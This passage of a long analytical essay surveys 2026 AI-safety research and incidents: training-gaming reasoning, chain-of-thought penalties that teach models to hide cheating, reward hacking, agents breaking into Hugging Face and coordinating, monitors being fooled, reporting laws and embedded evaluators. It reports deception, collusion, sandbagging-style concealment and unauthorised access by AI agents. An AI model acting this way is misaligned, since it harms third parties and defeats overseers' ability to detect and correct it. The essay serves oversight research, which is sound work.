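Some models already reason about training in the way Karnofsky feared. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes a model that occasionally reasoned, unprompted, that a bad act might be reinforced and become more likely later. In the paper's examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals its developer would approve of. A model with worse goals could use the same reasoning to behave well until training ended, though the paper doesn't report one that did.

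The 2026 incidents complicate the hope that models will treat chances to seize control as illusions. Karnofsky assumed that a model that suspected an illusion would expect a penalty and hold back. But Mythos 5 kept attacking real developers while insisting that they were simulated. It treated attacks as allowed in an exercise. A model's belief that it is in a simulation protects people only if the model also expects a penalty for misbehaving there.

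### Testing without punishment

Karnofsky suggests instead giving some tests that never lead to a penalty. In one design, his fictional company Magma puts an AI in a virtual environment where it is supposed to help weaker AIs but could seize control of everything. Magma promises to spend $10 million running the environment and then shut down both the environment and the AI, whatever the AI does. An AI that wants control therefore has no reason to wait, and if it takes over the environment, Magma has a warning that the AI is dangerous.

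The AI might still behave well so that later systems get a better chance. Karnofsky thought this would be an unattractive gamble for the AI, because it would give up $10 million of resources in the hope that some distant successor would repay it. A more practical difficulty is that the AI has to believe the promise. If it suspects a trick, it may behave well for the same reason it would in any other test.

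He also proposed intense, random audits. Magma might take code that its normal process had approved and spend 100 times the usual effort examining it, or re-examine early training runs with tools that didn't exist at the time. He made the same argument about examining a model's internal activity. If Magma penalises activity that looks dishonest, it may train the AI to make its internal activity look honest. If Magma uses the method only for testing, the AI hasn't been trained this way, so the test is much more likely to reveal a problem. By this reasoning, Anthropic's examination of Mythos Preview's internal activity is useful largely because Anthropic can compare the results with behaviour that the examination hasn't been used to shape.

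Karnofsky thinks that if an audit finds a problem, Magma should probably conclude that its methods aren't working, look for fundamental improvements and warn others, rather than just penalise the behaviour and move on. The whole training process allowed the problem, and a penalty may fix only the few cases the audit found.

Retraining until the model passes an audit is risky for a related reason. Suppose each attempt has a 10 percent chance of removing the problem, a 10 percent chance of hiding it from the audit, and an 80 percent chance of failing again. Half of the models that eventually pass will then have a hidden problem. The audit has shaped the model even though nobody used it as a penalty. A second audit that plays no part in the decision to retrain would help.

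Audits can also miss things. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) cites a benchmark on which the auditing systems that developers use largely failed against models deliberately made hard to audit. When Rosu and Wang trained an AI auditor with simple rewards, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it hadn't established. A better reward, based on comparing two investigations of the same model, brought the small model Haiku 4.5 level with Opus 4.6 overall. Haiku 4.5's realism score rose from 4.6 to 14.0, about the same as Opus 4.6's 13.1.

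### When the penalty falls on written reasoning

Written reasoning is an obvious target for penalties because it often contains explicit plans to cheat. In March 2025 OpenAI published an experiment in which a weaker model, GPT-4o, monitored the reasoning of a stronger model that was being trained to program. For two common kinds of cheating, the monitor detected 95 percent of cases when it had access to the reasoning and 60 percent when it had access only to the actions.

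OpenAI then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. Light training of this kind produced a more capable and better-behaved agent, but after more of it the agent still cheated and no longer revealed this in its reasoning, so the monitor stopped noticing. OpenAI recommended that developers avoid putting strong pressure of this kind on reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a later paper from the company, warns that developers may also apply such pressure by accident, or indirectly by rewarding shorter reasoning.

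In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded written reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear decline in how well monitors could read the reasoning, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed 80 percent of the extra concern about deploying these models that the accident would otherwise have caused.

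Google's experience was worse. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accident in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives more detail in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The accident affected a small training run that was not part of any production model, so the report's figures for it don't describe Argon itself.

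| Over the training run | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Words about cheating in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with cheating | Up 26% |
| Share of cheating that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The 61 percent fall was in suspicious vocabulary, and it is easy to mistake for a fall in cheating. If cheating rose by the same 26 percent as the features associated with it, there were 126 instances at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent instances would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from about 89 to 80. A supervisor who counted suspicious words would have thought cheating had more than halved, even though it had grown.

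In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning from the grader, the frequency of words about cheating stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the fall, though it comes from one small run. It isn't clear why Google found a large effect and OpenAI didn't, but OpenAI may have applied less pressure. OpenAI expects that enough pressure would make reasoning less informative, and it still aims not to grade reasoning. Google gave the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

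In a smaller experiment, *hacktrace* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write code and penalised it using a simple monitor based on the words in its output. At first, the monitor rated a random cheating answer more suspicious than a random honest one 96 percent of the time. After 240 training steps, it did so only 14 percent of the time, much worse than guessing. Cheating had returned and made up 46 percent of the training answers that passed. A second monitor, which the researchers had left out of the reward, still flagged 96 percent of those cheats.

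The researchers also tried basing the penalty on the second monitor, hacktrace. With a strong enough penalty and longer training, cheating fell to zero, compared with 50.9 percent under a penalty based on the model's own reports. At half that strength, the hacktrace penalty did worse than the self-report penalty. So using a monitor as a penalty doesn't always make it unreliable, but a developer can't tell whether it has without a second monitor that isn't used in training.

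### When the penalty falls on the act

Penalising the act itself has worked better, at least when supervisors can reliably detect it. *Countdown-Code* (2026) uses a simple test environment in which researchers can always tell whether a model solved the problem or cheated. A fixed penalty for each detected cheat reduced cheating while the model kept getting better at the real task. Cheating also fell on programming tests not used in training. As the researchers raised the penalty for one model, its cheating rate fell from 38 to 15 percent on one test and from 14 to 3 percent on another.

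Results on real tasks are rarely so clear. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) tests a system that looks for bad habits during training and adds each one to a list of penalties. Some habits became much less frequent once listed, but others persisted, and the list kept growing. At least one habit spread as if there were no penalties until a penalty was added for it specifically. This is a mild version of Karnofsky's problem, because the penalties apply to behaviours that supervisors have noticed, while his list was meant to include ones that nobody has thought of.

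Another option is to remove bad examples before training, but the evidence on this is mixed. In *Countdown-Code*, removing every example of cheating from the early training data kept cheating near zero throughout later training. But Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, report that filtering often works surprisingly badly on Google's Gemini models. For example, dropping certain prompts from the training data didn't remove blackmail in a contrived scenario, but having a different model write the answers to the same prompts did. They still don't know which features of the data produce the behaviour.

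Leaving cheating unpenalised can be harmful too. In 2025 Anthropic taught a model about ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks from Anthropic's production training where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began faking good behaviour, cooperating with malicious actors and attempting to sabotage work, including the code for the study itself. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in similar chats, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

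Anthropic found that either preventing the cheating or broadening the safety training avoided this spread. More surprisingly, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting also largely stopped the spread, though the model still cheated. What a model learns from being rewarded for an act seems to depend partly on whether it regards the act as forbidden. This is a reason to worry about OpenAI's training runs, in which agents questioned whether they were allowed to do something, did it and were rewarded.

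Good character doesn't fully protect a model from the effects of such rewards. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tested two models trained to have a particular character, one from assigned rules and the other from rules grounded in values. After further training that rewarded cheating, the first model cheated on 52 percent of a set of impossible programming tasks and the second on 13 percent, compared with 0.5 and 6.4 percent after ordinary programming training. Mixing in more training on the models' written principles didn't reduce cheating on tasks of this kind, though it did on another test. A developer who prefers to build character, as Anthropic does, therefore still has to stop rewarding bad behaviour.

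### OpenAI's training changes after July 2026

OpenAI already knew most of this when its agents broke into Hugging Face. Its response combines more monitoring with new penalties and rewards. The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety* reports that it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks.

The most promising change concerns tasks that are broken or impossible. OpenAI is making wider use of graders that assess how an agent did a task as well as whether it finished. They reward an agent for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping safely, so an agent stuck on an impossible task benefits from saying so. But an agent might also learn to declare hard tasks impossible. To prevent that, OpenAI would need to know which tasks are broken, which is hard at the scale of its training runs.

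OpenAI is also building environments that train agents to distrust unauthorised instructions, such as the "GO" that one agent accepted from another in July. Other environments train agents to keep to their original task and permissions over long periods, even when they find exposed credentials or another agent tries to persuade them otherwise. This is close to what Karnofsky proposed, because the training uses temptations that have worked on the agents and penalises giving in to them.

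OpenAI says it will add more material on unauthorised access and harm to third parties to its models' earliest training, before reinforcement learning, and filter out more AI-written text that might teach bad behaviour. It is also setting thresholds for stepping in when misbehaviour appears during a training run. Depending on severity, staff would contain the model at once, correct the problem during the run, or correct it before the next one. Karnofsky's advice on failed audits is relevant to the last two responses, because correcting a problem could mean finding its cause or adding another penalty.

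OpenAI hasn't published any measurement of this training's effect. The more than 100-fold fall in break-ins came from changes to a model's instructions and surrounding software, without any new training. The closest outside evidence is discouraging, since GPT-6 Astra did worse than the older GPT-5.6 Sol in the simulated follow-up to the UK incident. But Astra usually recognised the simulation, and OpenAI hasn't said how much of the new training Astra received.

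Earlier work gives some reason for hope. OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model after a separate set of incidents, then built tests from the failures. It found that models that did better on these tests also behaved more safely in real use. OpenAI has also reported that training on realistic scenarios for traits such as truthfulness and accepting correction improves behaviour more broadly. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on one of OpenAI's open models but got much weaker ones on other models. They suspect that their training data wasn't good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

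Safe stopping isn't especially hard to measure. The web page *Reward Hacking* summarises figures that Anthropic published for Mythos Preview in April. On impossible programming problems, the model cheated 37.5 percent of the time, or 20 percent when told not to. On impossible tasks using a graphical interface, a similar instruction cut its cheating rate from 13.3 to 3.8 percent, while the older Opus 4.6 cheated more with the instruction (31.6 percent) than without it (24 percent). If OpenAI published comparable figures from before and after the new training, readers could see whether its agents have learned to stop.

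In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, Mowshowitz argued in July that better safeguards would not be enough, that developers have to fix the training process, and that nobody knows how. The claim that nobody knows how is a little too strong, since the experiments on penalising the behaviours and removing rewards for cheating show partial fixes. But those experiments mostly used small models and simple tasks, where the researchers could see every cheat.

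### Which signals to leave alone

The evidence favours penalising acts that supervisors can verify without the model's help. If supervisors find from network records that an agent used a credential without permission, a penalty discourages it from doing so again. The agent may also learn to evade the records, but changing them is much harder for it than changing its own account of what it did. Training should also reward an agent for stopping and honestly reporting that it can't complete a task, because penalties alone give it no good option when the task is impossible.

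Written reasoning and internal activity are more useful if developers monitor them but keep them out of the reward. They can show why an agent did something, which other records seldom do, and a penalty could destroy that information while the behaviour continues. Without the penalty, developers have to tolerate some undesirable reasoning and give up the early improvement that OpenAI saw in 2025. But developers who accept that improvement may not be able to tell when it stops being genuine.

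Keeping an agent's reasoning out of its reward takes care. If a monitor reads the reasoning, sees that the agent is cheating and stops the run, counting that run as a failure penalises the reasoning. Even discarding the run biases training slightly towards cheats that the monitor misses, because those still earn reward. It is better to use the alert to find the loophole and close it for every agent, whether or not the agent's reasoning revealed the cheating. If other records confirm the act that the alert revealed, the developer can penalise that act wherever those records show it.

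Some tests of the acts themselves should also stay out of training. Developers can train on most of the situations they find that tempt a model to misbehave, but they need to hold back some of a different kind, because a model that has only learned to recognise the situations it was trained on will still do well on similar ones.

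## Warning indicators, company rules and reporting laws

A developer that holds some signals back from training still has to decide which of them are cause for concern and whom to tell. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, February 2026) proposed borrowing a method for this from military intelligence. During the Cold War, American analysts listed what they would expect to see before an attack, such as a build-up of equipment, and then watched for those signs.

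### Indicators and indications

The framework, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, defines an indicator as a behaviour that would be worrying in an AI system, and an indication as a documented case of that behaviour, in a laboratory or in real use. Analysts can therefore agree on what to look for before it happens.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised resource acquisition, goal misgeneralisation (competently pursuing a goal that only looked right in training) and gradual drift in behaviour. Of Karnofsky's three steps, only seeking sensitive resources has its own indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition. That indicator also includes gaining extra permissions and reaching restricted networks, so it covers many uses of security holes. Coordination with other AIs is only a part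 of manipulation, where it is easy to overlook.

The framework also has six warning levels:

- Level 0: nobody has observed any indications.
- Level 1: indications appear only in research or controlled tests.
- Level 2: there are isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings point to the same indicator.
- Level 3: incidents in real use form a consistent pattern, or two or more indicators appear together in one system.
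- Level 4: incidents are widespread, with three or more indicators in a single case, deliberate concealment and measurable harm.
- Level 5: control has broken down, corrective measures don't work and the harm is on a large scale.

In April, the Institute for Security and Technology sorted the Mythos Preview incidents by indicator but did not give them a level. It classed the model's searches for credentials as unauthorised resource acquisition, its accidental stopping of other people's evaluations as goal misgeneralisation, and its cover-ups as deception and self-preserving behaviour. It classed the model's private awareness of being tested and its occasional attempts to obscure things from graders as scheming and deception.

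Some of these labels imply more about motive than anyone knows. The framework counts hiding an error as self-preserving behaviour, but Anthropic's evidence was that the models hid things to get a task accepted. A reader who saw only the label might think the model was afraid of being shut down.

The levels can be hard to apply. In August, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed the OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI incidents at Level 2. This seems low by the institute's own criteria, under which two indicators in the same system are enough for Level 3. The report found three in the attack on the software project: unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation. The levels also depend on whether an incident happened in a test or in real use, and these incidents happened in tests that reached real systems.

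The same analysis matched the OpenAI incident to resource acquisition and goal misgeneralisation, but left the agents' collaboration as an open question. OpenAI had already said that the agents worked together, though it had not yet published its full report. If coordination had been a separate indicator, the analysts would have had to decide whether the incident qualified.

### METR's catalogue of incidents

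In its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, METR asked the narrower question of whether the AI agents inside AI companies could start a rogue deployment, the first step in Cotra's takeover scenario. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and some private information. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings. In February and March, agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

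METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. Each case is scored for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and for deception. Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The top tier covers acts that could withstand active investigation or attempts to shut the agent down. This is close to Karnofsky's idea of judging acts by what they do to supervisors, and it avoids having to guess what the agent wanted.

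In 25 cases the agent both overreached and acted deceptively, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled its user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case if the companies had applied it. Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in tests where the reasoning monitors were off.

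The monitors have weaknesses. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled its monitors with modest effort. But the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have revealed the plan almost immediately if the monitors had read them, and an AI has to do much of its planning in text that monitors can read. METR's *Updates* reports that a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, published in October, also found several new weaknesses.

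The catalogue can't show which company's agents behave worst. Of the 44 cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, 3 from an OpenAI blog post and 18 from METR's own tests, and companies shared the other 2 anonymously. Anthropic probably dominates the public cases because it published more. METR found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and chose the most interesting of its own cases for the catalogue. It can't rule out that companies missed or withheld much worse incidents.

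Some evidence suggests that companies keep incidents to themselves. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that OpenAI employees came forward with other cases after the Hugging Face break-in. One told TIME that "related incidents have been happening for a while". A catalogue built on voluntary disclosure also penalises companies for being open, because the one that reports the most incidents looks the worst.

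### What the companies forbid

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have each published rules for how their models should behave, and Karnofsky's three steps are useful for testing how those rules are worded.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, covers all three steps. Claude should not seek power in unauthorised ways, try to escape monitoring, or collude with other AIs, including copies of itself, in unsafe behaviour. The constitution has no outright ban on exploiting security holes, which would rule out legitimate security testing, but it gives guidance on blocked tasks. If Claude lacks a permission, it should guard against motivated reasoning and be slow to decide that a situation isn't real or that a safeguard doesn't apply. It may simply report that it can't do the task. Mythos 5 did almost the opposite when it persuaded itself that a real software developer was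 part of an exercise.

OpenAI's Model Spec is most explicit about resources. Since September 2025 it has ruled out pursuing self-preservation, escape from shutdown, or the accumulation of computing power, data or credentials as ends in themselves. The agents in July mostly sought credentials in order to pass a test, so a separate rule covers their case better. It requires an agent to stay within an agreed scope, which limits the intermediate goals it may pursue and the side effects it may cause. This would also forbid breaking into a system outside the task. The document is less direct about coordination. Text from tools and other untrusted sources carries no authority by default, so an agent should not have accepted a "GO" from a message board as permission. But that rule only covers whom to obey, and most of the agents on the board were sharing information rather than giving orders.

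Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, has the plainest rule about blocked tasks. According to THE Journal, a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules, and it must accept being shut down. The ban on workarounds forbids exploiting a security hole or borrowing a credential to finish a job. It doesn't forbid agents from communicating with each other unless another rule already does. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned to use a revised version to guide its models from 2027.

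OpenAI's rule about scope was ten months old when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and many of them wrote that the attack was outside their task, so the rule's wording was not the main problem. Written rules still let people who grade or audit a model point to the rule it broke. But a company can change its own rules, and it decides whether to tell anyone that a model has broken them.

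### What the law counts as an incident

The Institute for Security and Technology objected to Anthropic's comparison of a capable model to a mountain guide, because climbers choose to take the risk. It thought people affected by AI were more like passengers on a plane. Hugging Face, for example, hadn't chosen to take part in OpenAI's test. The risk to people who haven't chosen it is a good reason to make developers report serious incidents to someone outside the company, and California and New York have passed laws that require this.

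California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They have 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count:

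- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

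The first three don't cover the July incident. OpenAI's agents were out of its control for days, but nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The law makes loss of control reportable only after it has injured someone, so it doesn't cover a precursor that did no physical harm.

The fourth is the only one that doesn't require harm, and it might cover this incident. The agents got around network controls, altered some transcripts and worked hard to fool a scorer. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exception for tests probably wouldn't apply. But using a security hole to get past a firewall is not obviously deception, and OpenAI could also argue that stealing test data doesn't show a higher risk of 50 deaths. OpenAI probably did not have to report the incident under SB 53, though a lawyer could argue that it did.

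This definition gives odd results in other cases too. Mythos 5 lied to strangers when it invented a second engineer to vouch for malware. The fourth category covers only deception of the developer, so it excludes this lie and would exclude even a much more elaborate fraud on the public. Mythos Preview's disguised request for permissions fits the deception part better, although it was a far smaller act and hardly suggested a catastrophe.

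SB 53 does cover precursors, but less directly. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of these risks. A summary might mention a case like July's, but the developer decides how much to include.

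New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it placed no duty on OpenAI in July. It gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident. Its final definition of an incident closely follows California's, but the version the legislature passed in June 2025 was much broader. That version included a model acting on its own without a user's request, and a critical failure of technical controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. The July incident would have fitted that definition much more easily. The 72 hours could also start once the developer knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred, even if it wasn't certain.

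That difference could have mattered more than the length of the deadline, because a short deadline helps with prevention only if the definition of a reportable incident includes warnings as well as disasters. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders worked out that agents were using the package service to reach other systems. If that had been reportable, a 72-hour limit would have expired on 30 June, eleven days before the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems. A 15-day limit would have expired on 12 July, the day after they got in.

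### The European code and a broader American bill

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and OpenAI has signed it. Loss of control is one of four risks that signatories must always assess for their most capable models. The code describes it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and names deception and power-seeking as possible sources. It also lists a tendency to collude with other AIs as something to consider, so it comes closer to Karnofsky's list than either state law does.

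Its reporting rules are broader too. Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days of learning of the model's involvement, even if nobody was injured. The break-in at Hugging Face looks like such a breach. The main doubt is which model counts, because the AI Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market. OpenAI never meant to release the research model, so its duty to report might have depended on GPT-5.6 Sol's smaller part in the attack.

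The deadlines would most naturally run from 20 July, when OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible.

| Rule | Did OpenAI have to report the July incident? | To whom | Deadline, counted from 20 July |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Probably not; only the deception category might apply | Office of Emergency Services | 4 August |
| New York's RAISE Act | No, because it was not yet in force; doubtful even if it had been | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 23 July |
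| EU code of practice | Probably, if GPT-5.6 Sol's part was enough | The European Commission's AI Office | 25 July |

OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, before any of these dates, so the laws would not have made this disclosure faster. They would matter more for incidents that a company would prefer not to announce, and in those cases an unclear definition gives the company a reason to stay silent.

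By contrast, a federal bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, defines a "loss-of-control scenario" very broadly. As Tkeshelashvili and colleagues summarise it, the term includes a system behaving contrary to instructions, operating beyond its intended scope or subverting oversight. The July incident would plainly count, but the gym booking might too, and perhaps even a chatbot that ignores a request to be brief. An agency that received reports of all such cases could easily miss the serious ones.

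A law should be able to draw the line somewhere between the two. For example, it could require a report when an agent defeats a control that its supervisors were relying on, or enters an outsider's system without permission, even if no one is harmed. That rule would have covered both OpenAI's outage of 5 July and the break-in, but not the chatbot. The law could also draw the line using METR's tiers for overreach and deception.

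Research on incidents also commonly starts from harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* defines an incident as an event that directly or indirectly causes harm. It also points out that most reporting relies on public data, which leaves out useful and sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning. A better definition wouldn't solve that problem. A regulator would learn very little from a report that OpenAI's agents had scanned a network if the report left out the agents' reasons for doing it.

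The sponsors of the two state laws, Scott Wiener of California and Alex Bores of New York, evidently wanted more than the laws provide. In September, they joined the Illinois representative Daniel Didech in asking AI companies for an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). They called the agents' behaviour alarming and a warning shot.

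### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The dates support this, since METR published its pre-release evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the same day that OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights over the package service. The research model was never going to have such an evaluation.

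In October, Anthropic gave a METR team what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls employee-like access. According to *Anthropic lets independent researchers look "under the hood"*, a Ukrainian news report (Sizov, 2026), six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams, and Anthropic encourages its employees to speak to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic compares them to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Unlike those examiners, whom a bank can't send away, the METR staff are at Anthropic by agreement.

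Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in a few categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

An assessment from November shows why this right matters. METR studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they can't check the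 conclusions themselves. Evidence about a break-in might be less useful to competitors, but an incident could easily be caused by details of a model's training that are trade secrets.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo's project is the closest to the subject of Karnofsky's list. According to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months looking for attempts by models to subvert their own alignment or control, or that of their successors. They will examine whether training encourages such attempts, whether tests can bring them out, whether they happen in internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind them. The question about training was outside the scope of the METR and Redwood investigation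 in August.

The other published plan, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, is shorter and describes six weeks on site reviewing how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it falls short of the promise, but thinks the four organisations are good choices and the work is worth having. An evaluator with a fixed scope could miss incidents nobody expects, whereas one with an employee's access might have come across the message board in May while looking for something else, and would have had no experiment of its own to protect.

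Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least be able to tell which questions it couldn't investigate. Neither company's arrangement lets an evaluator stop a test.

### Investigations after an incident

On 28 July, before its own visit to OpenAI, METR proposed that companies log incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants to know which models took part, which safeguards were on, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators would also try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the company's planned fixes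 would deal with it.

In a full investigation, investigators would have to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier cases. METR also suggests removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. OpenAI's account of its research model and the paper on ROME both lack this kind of comparison. Because a full investigation could take weeks or months, METR suggests a narrower first stage to establish basic facts quickly.

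The August investigation was closer to that first stage, and OpenAI limited the investigation's scope. Fortune (2026) cites Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way. The article calls for a regulator that can compel companies to hand over evidence.

Two experts quoted by Common Dreams, Arnold and Llerena, point out that no US government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate such an incident. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and work with groups such as METR. This would fix the main weakness of METR's proposal, under which the company being investigated still decides how much access to give. Their proposal would also need to specify when the body can investigate. If it could act only after an incident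 that met California's definition, it probably couldn't have investigated this one.
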